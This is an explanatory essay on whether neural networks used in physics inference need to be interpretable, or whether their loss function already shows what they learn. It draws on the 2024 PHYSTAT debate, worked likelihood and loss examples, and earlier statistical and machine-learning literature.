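# Interpretability of neural networks used in statistical inference, and whether the loss function makes it unnecessary

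## Likelihoods, losses and what people mean by interpretability

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data affected by chance. Particle physicists use the debris of collisions to infer a particle's mass, and cosmologists use maps of galaxies to infer how much matter the universe contains. Both now leave part of this work to neural networks, functions with so many adjustable numbers (often millions) that nobody can follow what they do by reading the numbers. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Thoughts on the Meeting*, the statistician Mikael Kuusela (2024) observed that scientists are usually happy with a complicated maximum-likelihood estimate without asking which features of the data it picks up. He asked whether they always need to know this about a neural network, given that they can usually tell from its loss function what it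 is learning.

### A likelihood worked through

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions for the data. One or more unknown numbers, called parameters, specify a particular distribution in the family. Suppose ten particles cross a detector, which registers seven of them. In a simple model, the detector registers each particle independently with the same probability θ. The probability of seven hits in ten is then 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of orders in which seven hits and three misses can occur.

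Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they hold the data fixed and let θ vary. It equals 0.117 at θ = 0.5, 0.267 at θ = 0.7 and 0.057 at θ = 0.9. Of all values of θ, 0.7 gives the highest likelihood, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. Dividing one likelihood by another gives a likelihood ratio; for example, seven hits in ten are about 2.3 times as probable if θ is 0.7 as if it is 0.5.

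A best value alone doesn't show how far off it might be. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, describe the two traditions for expressing this uncertainty. Frequentists treat the parameter as fixed and the data as varying between repetitions of the experiment. They look for a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, called the coverage. One common procedure keeps every θ whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. At a nominal 95%, it gives an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.92 here, although it is strictly justified only for large samples and ten particles is a small sample.

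Bayesians treat the parameter as uncertain. They start with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed before seeing the data, then multiply it by the likelihood and rescale to get a posterior distribution. If every θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at the start, the posterior puts about 89% of its probability on values above one half. Particle physicists mostly use frequentist methods, since a collider repeats the same experiment millions of times. Astronomers lean towards Bayesian methods because they often see an event only once.

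The estimate in this example is a simple function of the data, hits divided by particles. With a more elaborate model, the best-fitting value can depend on the data in a way no one could describe in words. This is what Kuusela meant by a "really messy function", and statisticians routinely use such estimates.

### Training as the minimisation of a loss

A loss function measures how far a model's output is from the right answer, and training searches for the parameter values that minimize the average loss over the training data. In the detector example, the loss for each particle can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is −log θ for a hit and −log(1 − θ) for a miss. Averaged over the ten particles, the loss is 0.693 at θ = 0.5, 0.611 at θ = 0.7 and 0.765 at θ = 0.9. Its minimum is at 0.7, where the likelihood had its maximum. For this loss,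 training is the same calculation as fitting by maximum likelihood.

A neural network differs from this in scale and in that its output depends on an input. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) lists five parts: a system in the world, a dataset sampled from it, a function that approximates the relation between inputs and answers in the dataset, a model that computes the function, and an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. No formula gives the best parameters of a large network, so the optimiser changes them in small steps, each of which should lower the loss a little. Researchers usually hold back part of the data as a test set, to check whether the function also works on examples that were not used to fit it.

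The population minimiser also matters for Kuusela's argument. It is the function that would have the lowest average loss given unlimited training data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. People can often work it out by hand, without training a model. Depending on the loss, it may be, for example, an average, a class probability or a likelihood ratio.

### Why simulators bring networks in

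The detector example had a formula for its likelihood, but much of modern physics does not. To predict what a collider will record, physicists run a chain of programs that generate the particles a collision produces and then follow them through the detector. Each run includes a long series of random intermediate events that no instrument observes. Computing the probability of a particular recording would require adding up the contributions of every such series that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up.

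CERN Courier's *Data analysis in the age of AI* (2024) explains that it is relatively straightforward to go from a theory to simulated observations but much harder to go back, because the predictions exist only as simulated events and most statistical methods need a formula. Cosmologists have the same problem. Lucie-Smith (2024), in *Astro/Cosmo Highlights*, lists obstacles that include simulations that need a lot of computing, strongly non-linear gravity, uncertainty about galaxy formation, and likelihoods with too many dimensions to compute.

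Simulation-based inference tries to estimate parameters anyway. In Kuusela's summary, one draws many parameter values and runs the simulator once for each, which produces many pairs of a known parameter value and its artificial data. The task is then to work out which parameter values could have generated the real data. Physicists used to make this manageable by reducing each event to a few summary numbers, but networks can take in many more quantities at once. CERN Courier reported good approximations of distributions with 20 to 100 dimensions.

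Researchers use the network for different tasks within this scheme. The simplest is estimating the parameter. A network can also output the whole posterior, which saves a step, but Heinrich (2024) points out in *Impressions* that this builds the prior into the network. If the network learns the likelihood instead, the user can change the prior afterwards, but this requires more computation.

The remaining job is estimating the likelihood ratio, which is the job particle physicists mention most in this debate. In a search for a new particle, "signal" means collisions in which the particle would appear, and "background" means collisions from known processes that resemble them. Physicists train a network on simulated examples of both, and it estimates how many times more probable a given collision is under signal than under background. In all of these jobs, the simulator supplies the right answers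 for training because the physicist chose the settings of each run. Those answers are exact for the simulation, which may not match the real world.

### What "interpretable" can mean

People agree that the neural networks used in statistical inference are hard to read, but they disagree on what would make one interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and concluded that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although researchers used the word as if it did. He sorted its uses into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a trained model.

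In the strictest sense of transparency, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation by hand in a reasonable time. A weaker requirement, decomposability, is that every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The training procedure can also be transparent, for instance if there is a proof that it will reach a unique solution. The detector estimate is transparent in all three senses. A large network has too many steps to work through by hand in a reasonable time, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that its training was not guaranteed in advance to succeed on a new problem.

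Post-hoc explanations, which mostly don't describe how a network computes its output, include verbal justifications, pictures of the network's internal representations, maps of the pixels that would most affect the output if changed, and lists of similar training examples. Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the computation in the doctor's brain, and the reasons need not describe it.

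Physicists have since settled on more specific terms, or at least three of them have proposed some. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, begin with a deliberately broad definition of a model: any fixed function that turns an input measurement into a prediction, given parameters that earlier data have fixed. Newton's law of gravitation is a model on this definition, and so is a network. They take as their axiom that machine-learned models are "no different than classical models, except in size". They then define two properties:

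- Interpretability concerns how far a person can grasp, at least roughly, what goes on inside a model as it turns inputs into outputs.
- Explainability concerns the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge of the subject.

Newton's law of gravitation is interpretable under the first definition because its form shows that doubling a mass doubles the force, whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Interpretability in this sense depends mainly on a model's form and, unlike explainability, requires no knowledge of physics. Cosmologists use a short empirical formula to describe how the density of a clump of dark matter falls with distance from its centre. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot derive its shape from anything more fundamental, so the formula is interpretable but poorly explained. According to Gambhir and colleagues, a model is rarely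 explainable without being interpretable, because one has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before connecting it with anything.

They also separate two routes to either property. The intrinsic route is to design the model so that people can understand it, by restricting its structure or building in known physics. The post-hoc route is to analyse a model after training. This use of "post-hoc" differs slightly from Lipton's. He contrasted it with transparency, whereas Gambhir and colleagues use it only to describe when the analysis happens, and such an analysis may well uncover some of the mechanism.

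These definitions do not provide a way to measure the properties they describe, which their proposers say depend on the user. Gambhir (2025), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics*, gave students examples of the scale. The function 3x + 2 is highly interpretable. A pseudo-random number generator is barely interpretable, even for someone who has all of its code, because reading the code does little to help predict the next number. Someone can therefore have access to a network's parameters without understanding the network.

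Other writers define these terms differently. CERN Courier uses "explainable" for knowing which inputs a model used and how much each counted, which Gambhir and colleagues would count as interpretability, and reserves "interpretable" for knowledge in the form of simple theories. Räz treats explainable AI as a part of interpretability. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree on whether it is interpretable, so Lipton asked anyone making claims about interpretability to define the term first.

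Kuusela credited the physicist Jesse Thaler with a less formal, joking definition of interpretability as a "warm, fuzzy feeling that you understand what your NN [neural network] is doing". Such a feeling can exist without any gain in accuracy. In his own talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (2024), Thaler wanted goals that one can act on, including assessing the sources of systematic uncertainty (error that does not shrink as more data arrive) and finding simple structures in high-dimensional data.

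### The London meeting

Thaler and Kuusela both spoke at a PHYSTAT workshop held at Imperial College London from 9 to 12 September 2024. PHYSTAT is a series that has dealt with the statistical problems of particle physics and neighbouring fields since 2000. In the announcement, PHYSTAT's *Statistics meets ML*, the organisers wrote that machine learning tends to be more precise than traditional methods and that the question is whether it is also more accurate. A measurement can have a small stated error and still be wrong. They added that it is generally hard to understand what procedure a machine-learning method has adopted, and under "Interpretable AI" they asked whether it is necessary and how to achieve it.

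PHYSTAT's *Discussion Topics* (2024) retells a story, "probably apocryphal", about a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs because all the cats in its training photographs lay on living-room couches while the dogs ran about in fields. Physicists have a similar worry about soft (low-energy) particles, which simulators may not describe well. The organisers asked how one can be sure that a network separates signal from background by significant features of the data, and not by how somebody simulated the soft particles. They also asked whether methods need to be interpretable at all or whether "it is enough just to check out their properties". They suggested that interpretability was perhaps becoming an unrealistic goal, and asked why a human physicist should be able to understand a very sophisticated network when no one expects a ten-year-old to understand one with a single hidden layer.

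Thaler had taken up these prompts on 10 September but could not stay for the discussion. Kuusela, Heinrich and Lucie-Smith gave closing talks on 12 September. Although Lucie-Smith remarked that most of the audience were machine learning enthusiasts, CERN Courier counted the debate on interpretability among the liveliest of the workshop and reported that it had ended, for the time being, without a conclusion.

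### Function, features and the world

Part of the difficulty is that a request to "understand the network" can be a request for quite different things. Someone may want to know what function the network has learned, which features it uses to compute that function, or what the result says about the world. (A feature here is an input variable, or a quantity computed from the inputs, that affects the output.)

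In the detector example, the function is the number of hits divided by the number of particles. The number of hits is the only feature of the hit-and-miss record that affects it, so their order makes no difference. An estimate of 0.7 means that the detector registers about seven particles in ten, provided that the model's assumptions hold. Suppose the record shows seven hits in a row followed by three misses. An engineer would suspect that the detector had broken down partway through. The correct maximum-likelihood estimate for the model would still be 0.7, but it would be a poor description of the detector.

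Similarly, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may have learned to give excellent probabilities for photographs like those in its training set by relying on the couches and grass in them. A zoologist would learn nothing from it about the difference between the animals.

Answering one of these questions therefore does not settle the others. A physicist can check on simulated collisions that a network's output is close to the true likelihood ratio without knowing which features produce it. Knowing the features also does not show that they reflect physics. Räz makes this distinction between understanding of a model and understanding with a model, which means using the model to explain the data or the system itself. Course notes from the University of Illinois, *Learning Physics from the Machines*, tell students to test a candidate finding with controlled simulations and independent data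 before they move from "the model uses this" to "this is physics". Kuusela similarly warned that without controlled experiments, the standard interpretability methods reveal only correlations between a network's inputs and outputs.

People in the debate disagree partly about which of these questions needs an answer. One view is that scientists already know from the loss function what a network has learned, so in ordinary inference they need not know its features. Another is that scientists must understand a model, at least in part, before they can trust it; Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability a necessary aspect of trusting and validating a model. A third view, which Kuusela also raised, is that even linear regression is hard to interpret, so people may be expecting networks to be more interpretable than much simpler methods ever were.

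## The view that the loss function already says what the network has learned

Kuusela said that statisticians accept messy maximum-likelihood estimates without asking which features of the data the estimates pick up. With a neural network, he said, one can usually work out from the loss function what the network is learning asymptotically, meaning as the training data grow without limit. His examples were a class probability, a likelihood ratio, a conditional mean and a score (the rate at which the logarithm of the likelihood changes with the parameter). He therefore questioned why people who accept a messy estimate should ask more of the network.

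He asked whether people always need to know the features "in those cases". He made an exception for searches for new phenomena of an unspecified kind, where he thought interpretability was highly desirable. The argument therefore covers networks whose population minimiser someone can write down. It depends on whether the loss determines that function and whether a network is enough like a maximum-likelihood fit for the comparison to hold.

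### Deriving the function from the loss

A population minimiser can be found one input at a time. If a model is flexible enough to represent any function, its output at each input x can be set separately, so the function with the lowest average loss overall also has the lowest average loss at every x.

Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the output c and the right answer y. Cases with the same x can have different right answers, and the average loss over them is

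average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (mean of y − c)².

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best output is the mean of y among cases with that x, or the conditional mean. If the same x occurs with the answers 2, 4 and 9, the best output is 5. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists the equivalents for other standard losses. If the loss is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the best output is the median, which is 4 here. When a physicist trains a network with squared error to estimate a parameter from simulated data, the best output is the mean of the parameter's posterior distribution. The prior is the distribution the physicist drew the simulated parameter values from.

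For telling signal from background, the usual loss is the one from the detector example: −log f for a signal event and −log(1 − f) for a background event, where f is the network's output. This loss goes by the name of cross-entropy. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of x under signal and background, and suppose that the training set contains equal numbers of both. Among the events at x, a share s = p/(p + q) are signal, so the average loss there is

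−s log f − (1 − s) log(1 − f).

In the detector example, the share of hits s was 0.7, and the minimum was at 0.7. In general, the slope of this expression is −s/f + (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = s. The ideal output is therefore the probability that an event at x is signal. Dividing f by 1 − f gives p/q, the likelihood ratio. *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman, 2023) describes this "likelihood ratio trick" as well known in statistics and frequently used in particle physics.

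In a simple example, a single measurement x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 1 under signal and 0 under background. The two densities are proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2) and exp(−x²/2), so their ratio is exp(x − 1/2). At x = 2 the ratio is about 4.48, and an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of signal and background events gives an output f of 4.48/5.48, or 0.82. At x = 0.5, halfway between the two means, the ratio is 1 and the output is 0.5. If the training set had ten background events for every signal event, the output at x = 2 would fall to 0.31, and a physicist would have to multiply f/(1 − f) by ten to recover the ratio.

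Two days before Kuusela's talk, Thaler had presented a loss that gives the ratio directly. It is

L = −(mean of log f over P) + (mean of f − 1 over Q),

where P and Q are samples from the two distributions. At a given x this comes to −p log f + q(f − 1). Its slope, −p/f + q, is zero when f = p/q, so the ideal output at x = 2 is now 4.48 itself. Thaler remarked that many problems in particle physics can be put in this form. Rizvi and colleagues considered four losses that all lead to the likelihood ratio, two of them directly and two by way of f/(1 − f), and they generalised two of the four into whole families. The losses in such a family have the same ideal result but do not perform equally well on a finite training set.

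The minimum value of Thaler's loss is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q, which is the average of log(p/q) over data drawn from P. The divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q can change it. For the two bell curves above it equals 1/2, so with unlimited data no network could get the loss below −0.5.

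The same quantity shows why a network can learn a whole posterior. Suppose that for each simulated dataset x the network outputs a probability density f(θ | x) over the parameter, and the loss is −log f at the true θ. Averaged over all the simulations that produced the same x, this loss is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the network's density. Only the divergence depends on the network, and it is smallest when the two densities are the same. In the detector example, a physicist could draw many values of θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulate ten particles for each. Given seven hits, the ideal network would output a density proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, the same posterior that the formula gives.

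The first part of Kuusela's argument therefore holds up well. None of these derivations depends on the network's architecture or requires knowing which features the network uses. They do depend on the training data, because p and q are the distributions of the data the network was trained on. If simulated signal and simulated background differ in some artefact of the simulation, the correct likelihood ratio for the simulated data depends on that artefact. A network that minimises the population loss will use the artefact, just as an ideal classifier of cats and dogs would use the couches.

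### A messy estimate that statisticians accept

The other half of the comparison is easier to judge with an actual messy estimate. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal, so values far from the centre are common. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), where θ is the location of the peak. For normal data, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre is the average of the observations. For Cauchy data, it has to satisfy

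Σ (xᵢ − θ)/(1 + (xᵢ − θ)²) = 0,

where the sum runs over the observations. Multiplying out the denominators turns this into a polynomial equation. According to notes from the University of Toronto, its degree is 2n − 1 for n observations, so with only ten observations it is already 19. People solve it numerically, by starting from a guess and improving it step by step.

The Cauchy likelihood equation can have several solutions. For the four observations 0, 1, 2 and 50, the average is 13.25, but the Cauchy likelihood has its highest peak at about 1.02. It also has a much lower peak near 49.9, where a search that only moves uphill from 50 would stop. Reeds (1985) proved in *Asymptotic Number of Roots of Cauchy Location Likelihood Equations* that the number of such false peaks in large samples follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/π, so about 27% of large samples have at least one.

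The problem is harder when the width of the curve is also unknown. *Characterizations of the maximum likelihood estimator of the Cauchy distribution* (2021) proves that no closed formula for the estimate exists for samples of five, and gives a polynomial that has the estimate among its roots. Statisticians still use the estimate and don't consider the lack of a formula a reason to distrust it.

They do understand something about how the estimate uses the data, however. Rearranging the equation above shows that the estimate is a weighted average, in which each observation has the weight 1/(1 + (xᵢ − θ)²). In the example, the observation at 50 gets about 1/2400 of the weight of one at the peak. A Cauchy distribution often produces extreme values, so they are weak evidence of where the centre is. A statistician who can't write down the estimate can therefore still explain why it gives an outlier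 so little weight, though even this might not be possible with Kuusela's "really complex" model.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Statisticians also know what a maximum-likelihood fit does when its assumptions fail, which matters because they rarely believe a model is exactly right. If the data come from a distribution outside the model, there is no true parameter value for the estimate to approach, and it isn't obvious that the estimate approaches anything.

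Building on earlier work by Berk and Huber, Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) gave a general treatment of the problem, showing that under suitable conditions the estimate converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the reason. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood of a candidate f converges to its average under the true distribution g. That average equals a constant minus the divergence between g and f, so the candidate that maximizes this average also minimizes the divergence. The same identity explains why a network trained with the negative-log-density loss converges on the posterior.

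White also found that the standard tests become invalid when the model is wrong, and gave more general ones that remain valid. The standard errors also need correcting, and Stanford's notes include an example. Suppose someone models the waiting times between events with an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the rate of events. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate is one divided by the average waiting time. If 100 waiting times average 2 seconds, the estimated rate is 0.5 per second, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.05. But that formula assumes that the standard deviation of the waiting times equals their mean, as it does for an exponential distribution. If the standard deviation is actually 4 seconds, the corrected formula, called the sandwich estimator, gives a standard error of 0.10.

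This theory is still in everyday use. *Mind the second gap* (2026), which studies how gaps in a data record affect estimates of signal and noise, treats the maximum-likelihood estimate as centred on the closest parameter values in White's sense and takes the errors from the sandwich formula. According to *Double-estimation-friendly inference for high-dimensional misspecified models* (2019), people typically take White's result as reassurance that maximum likelihood is useful even though all models are wrong, as long as the model is a good enough approximation.

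The result supports Kuusela's argument up to a point, because it extends the parallel to networks too small to represent their population minimiser. If training succeeds, such a network ends up as close to the minimiser as its architecture allows, and for cross-entropy and negative log density, closeness is again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest fit may not give the quantity the analyst wanted. In the waiting-time example, 0.5 is a good estimate of the average rate, but the fitted distribution could be badly wrong about how often very long waits occur. White noted that the limit may or may not be the right value for the parameters of interest. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds that the sandwich estimator gives a more reliable standard error for whatever quantity the fit converges to, but does not show whether that quantity is the scientific parameter the analyst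 had in mind.

### Replacing the network with a formula

If the loss determines what a network learns, we should sometimes be able to do without the network. Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing Neural Networks by Optimal Analytical Predictors*, did this for the detection of phase transitions. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a material, as when a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. Physicists had trained networks on snapshots of simulated materials at many temperatures, then tried to locate the transition by finding the temperature at which a quantity computed from the networks' outputs peaked. This often worked, but nobody could say exactly why, or when it would fail.

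Arnold and Schäfer studied three methods and derived the population minimiser for each. In the method they call supervised learning, the physicist trains a classifier with cross-entropy to distinguish very cold snapshots from very hot ones, then applies it to the temperatures in between. The ideal output for a snapshot is its probability in the cold set divided by the sum of its probabilities in both sets, the same p/(p + q) as before. In the prediction-based method, the physicist trains a network with squared error to predict a snapshot's temperature. Its ideal output is a conditional mean, an average of all the temperatures weighted by how likely each is to produce that snapshot. In learning by confusion, the physicist splits the temperature range at many trial points, trains a classifier for each split, and looks for the split whose classifier is most accurate.

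These formulas contain only the probabilities of the snapshots at each temperature. For simulated magnets, Arnold and Schäfer estimated these probabilities by counting and evaluated the formulas without training a network. This took about as long as a single pass of training for a network with one hidden node. They also trained networks on all six physical systems they studied, and the large, well-trained networks gave results close to those of the formulas.

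The results were less reassuring for the Ising model, where the supervised method's ideal output gives the wrong critical temperature, even on large grids. The Ising model is the standard textbook model of a magnet, a grid of "spins" that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Below the critical temperature, about 2.27 in the model's natural units, most spins point the same way.

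The formula shows why. Close to absolute zero, almost every snapshot has all its spins aligned. A snapshot with even a few spins out of line almost never occurs in the cold training set, so the ideal classifier assigns it to the hot set. The classifier therefore detects perfect alignment rather than magnetism. The temperature at which perfect alignment disappears is largely unrelated to the critical temperature, and it moves towards zero as the grid gets larger.

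Earlier researchers had found the correct temperature with the same method because they had used small networks and penalised large weights. Arnold and Schäfer also found it with networks restricted in this way. When they used larger networks, trained for longer or weakened the penalty, the estimate moved towards the wrong temperature. The networks did equally well on new data, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. Networks with lower loss located the transition less accurately, which Arnold and Schäfer called a "fundamental mismatch" between the loss and the goal. Restricting the network doesn't always help, though. In another system they studied, Ising gauge theory, the supervised method's ideal output was right and restricted networks gave the wrong answer.

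This is some of the best evidence for Kuusela's premise, but it also shows a limit to it. Arnold and Schäfer explained both successes and failures by deriving population minimisers, without needing to inspect a network's features. But the small networks that found the right temperature had not reached their population minimiser, so the loss alone can't explain what they were doing. A physicist who wanted to know why they worked would have to look at the networks themselves, or at least at how their restrictions affected them. Thaler made a related point when he said that the desire for interpretability often arises when "we imperfectly specify the task we want to accomplish". A physicist who trains a classifier on hot and cold snapshots to find a critical temperature may have done this, whereas training with cross-entropy specifies the task well for someone who wants a likelihood ratio.

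### How far the comparison with maximum likelihood holds

A conventional fit comes with a theory of its errors and a stated model whose parameters mean something, both of which a network lacks by default.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the difference with data on pupils in Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher, Laura, first predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, on a scale from 0 to 20. Her linear model predicts 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each further point. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is 0.63 to 0.91, and if the model's assumptions hold, she can draw a conclusion about pupils from it. She then trains a three-layer network on all the available attributes, and the average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. (Part of this gain may come from the additional inputs, since the linear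 model had only one.) But no individual weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils. A large weight can raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a network can represent the world only as a whole, not through its individual parts. Laura can still learn from it, because she knows from the loss that it approximates the mean grade given all the attributes. To find out how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades, she averages the network's predictions over pupils with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore accept Kuusela's premise about the loss, but they treat it as a starting point for interpretation rather than a reason to skip interpretation. They also recommend that scientists audit a model, over several rounds if necessary, before drawing conclusions from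 it.

The lack of a stated model is less serious in the cases Kuusela had in mind, because in simulation-based inference the simulator is a stated model. A particle's mass has a definite meaning there, and physicists wrote down how it affects the collisions. The network approximates a likelihood, a ratio or a posterior that the simulator already defines. Its weights are more like the intermediate steps in a numerical search for the Cauchy estimate, which nobody tries to interpret. The comparison is much weaker for Laura, who has no simulator and wants to learn from the network itself how grades are related.

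The lack of a theory of errors matters in both settings. For the detector with seven hits in ten, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/10, or about 0.14, and the formula shows how it shrinks as more particles arrive. A network adds another error, the gap between the function it has learned and its population minimiser. White's theory gives no simple way to estimate this gap. It assumes a single best value of the parameters, but exchanging two hidden units in a typical network, along with their connections, changes the parameters and leaves the function exactly the same. A false peak is also easier to deal with in the Cauchy case, because a statistician can plot the likelihood against θ and see all of its peaks, which nobody can do for a million weights.

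Freiesleben and colleagues offer confidence intervals for what Laura learns from her network. They split the uncertainty into one part from the limited data used to query the network and another from the network's departure from the ideal function. To include the second part, they must assume that training would find the ideal function on average over many training sets. They call this assumption strong and "unfortunately not testable". Physicists are better placed because they can simulate new data with known answers and measure the network's error.

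Some of the old theory applies to any method. Kuusela reminded his audience that machine learning can't get around the fundamental limits of statistics, such as the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum for the variance of an unbiased estimate. The information in ten particles limits how precisely any network can estimate the detector's properties from them.

Kuusela also raised a case in which the loss leaves part of the answer open. Unfolding means removing a detector's blurring from a measured distribution. Many true distributions would look nearly the same after blurring, so any method has to favour some of them, for example the smoother ones. Statisticians call this preference regularisation, and in conventional unfolding they choose it explicitly. Kuusela listed as an open question what kind of regularisation the neural versions impose, and conjectured that it is implicit in the networks'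 structure and training. If he is right, physicists need to know more than the loss to tell which distributions such a method favours, although this extra knowledge is about the training procedure and not necessarily about features.

### The 2017 debate

Machine-learning researchers were arguing about whether they needed interpretability well before physicists took up the question in London. In *When do we need interpretability?*, published in March 2017, the biostatistician Roger Peng described the common view that nobody needs to know how a film recommendation works as long as the viewer likes the film, while a study of air pollution and lung cancer may need a more interpretable model. He expected this distinction to fade, arguing that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong and people need to know what to fix.

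That December, the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) held a symposium in Long Beach, California, whose contributions appear in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). It included a panel, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), on whether machine learning needs interpretability. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it does not. By one viewer's account, his main point was that testing matters most in the end, since drugs reach patients because they pass trials, and people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results.

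LeCun took a similar position in another dispute at the same conference, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because so many of its methods lacked a theoretical explanation. In his reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun agreed that understanding is good but wrote that in the history of technology, working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

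LeCun and Kuusela both doubt that people always need to know how a network works, but for different reasons. LeCun relied on tests, which measure how well a network performs on data like the test data, whatever function it has learned. Kuusela relied on a derivation, which identifies the ideal function but doesn't show how close a particular network has come to it. A physicist can use both methods by proving that the likelihood ratio minimises the expected loss and then checking the trained network on simulations. Neither step would reveal a difference between the simulations and real collisions.

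The statistician Dan Simpson answered LeCun in January 2018. He had seen only a Twitter summary of the debate, and he objected to its comparison with drug trials, which made them sound like trying things and hoping that few people die. The viewer who had watched the recording pointed out that LeCun had described trials that proceed in stages and stop early if too many patients die. Simpson's position depended on how easily new data could be obtained. He saw no reason to require interpretability for a game such as Go, where a computer can generate practically unlimited data for free. In the fields he worked in, new data came at a scientific or human cost, or could not be had at all. He argued that people in those fields who can't interpret a model have no way to check whether its predictions make sense.

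## The view that a model must be understood before it is trusted

Simpson was writing about fields where new data are scarce. Physicists can simulate as much data as their computers allow, yet some also want to understand a network before they rely on it. Gambhir and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view, in which scientists choose how interpretable to make a model and the right choice depends on the task. In a stronger version, statistical tests alone can never establish that a model is reliable.

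### Newton's law and a network fitted to the same orbits

Gambhir told students that interpretability is fundamentally about uncertainty, including uncertainty that error bars don't express, such as doubt about how a model will behave where nobody has tested it. He compared two models that predict the force between celestial bodies from their masses and positions. One is Newton's law, F = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is the only parameter that must be estimated from data. The other is a neural network with many weights, trained on the same astronomical observations. The network can be more accurate because it can represent functions that Newton's formula can't, including the corrections that general relativity requires. Newton's law is more precise because the data determine a single parameter better than they determine thousands.

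The formula also lets people draw conclusions without computing any orbits. If the estimate of G is 2% too high, every force is 2% too strong and a planet at a given average distance orbits about 1% too fast, but its orbit is still a closed ellipse. Gambhir and colleagues call this robustness. Nobody can predict how a slight error in one of the network's weights would affect the orbits. Even a very accurate network could produce orbits that don't close. If the force fell off as 1/r^2.01 instead of 1/r^2, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit would shift by about 1.8 degrees with every revolution.

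Newton's formula also makes one limit of its validity obvious, because the force grows without bound as r approaches zero. A physicist knows not to use the formula there, whereas a network might return an ordinary-looking number. The last advantage is transparency, since one physicist can give another Newton's law in a single line but would have to supply the network's architecture, its weights and an account of its training.

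These guarantees apply to the formula, however, and planets don't always move as it predicts. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, Mercury's closest point to the Sun drifts by an extra 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century, which general relativity explains and Newton's law does not. People can't find this failure by inspecting the formula, as they can the problem at zero distance, where r² is zero and the formula divides by it. Astronomers found the discrepancy because they could work out exactly what Newton's law implied for Mercury and compare that with observations. This supports the claim that understanding a model helps people decide where to test it and how to interpret the result, but they still need to run the test.

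### A table that minimises the loss

A look-up table can trivially minimize the loss on the training data by storing every training input with its right answer and returning that answer whenever the input comes up again. Its average squared error is zero as long as no input occurs twice with different answers, but it has no answer for inputs outside the training data. Gambhir and colleagues use this table as their example of a maximally unexplainable model. It could have fitted any dataset, so its fit to this one is uninformative.

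Kuusela's argument concerns the population minimiser, so the table isn't a counterexample to it. In the earlier example, cases with the same x had the answers 2, 4 and 9, and the best output was their mean, 5. If only the case with the answer 9 is in the training data, the table returns 9. It has the lowest possible training loss but is far from the function that minimises the population loss. A test on held-out data would reveal this without anyone having to interpret the table.

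A test set can't show how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in the set. For such inputs, Gambhir and colleagues think people need to know the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency of the model and its training procedure to favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Many networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new cases. Gambhir and colleagues attribute this partly to training procedures that favour smooth functions, which suit many datasets but not all. They argue that if the bias is unknown, nobody can tell whether a network's success will carry over to new data. This is convincing for inputs of a new kind but less so for new data from the same source as the test set, since good results on the test set are evidence about those data whatever the bias.

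### A good tagger for what?

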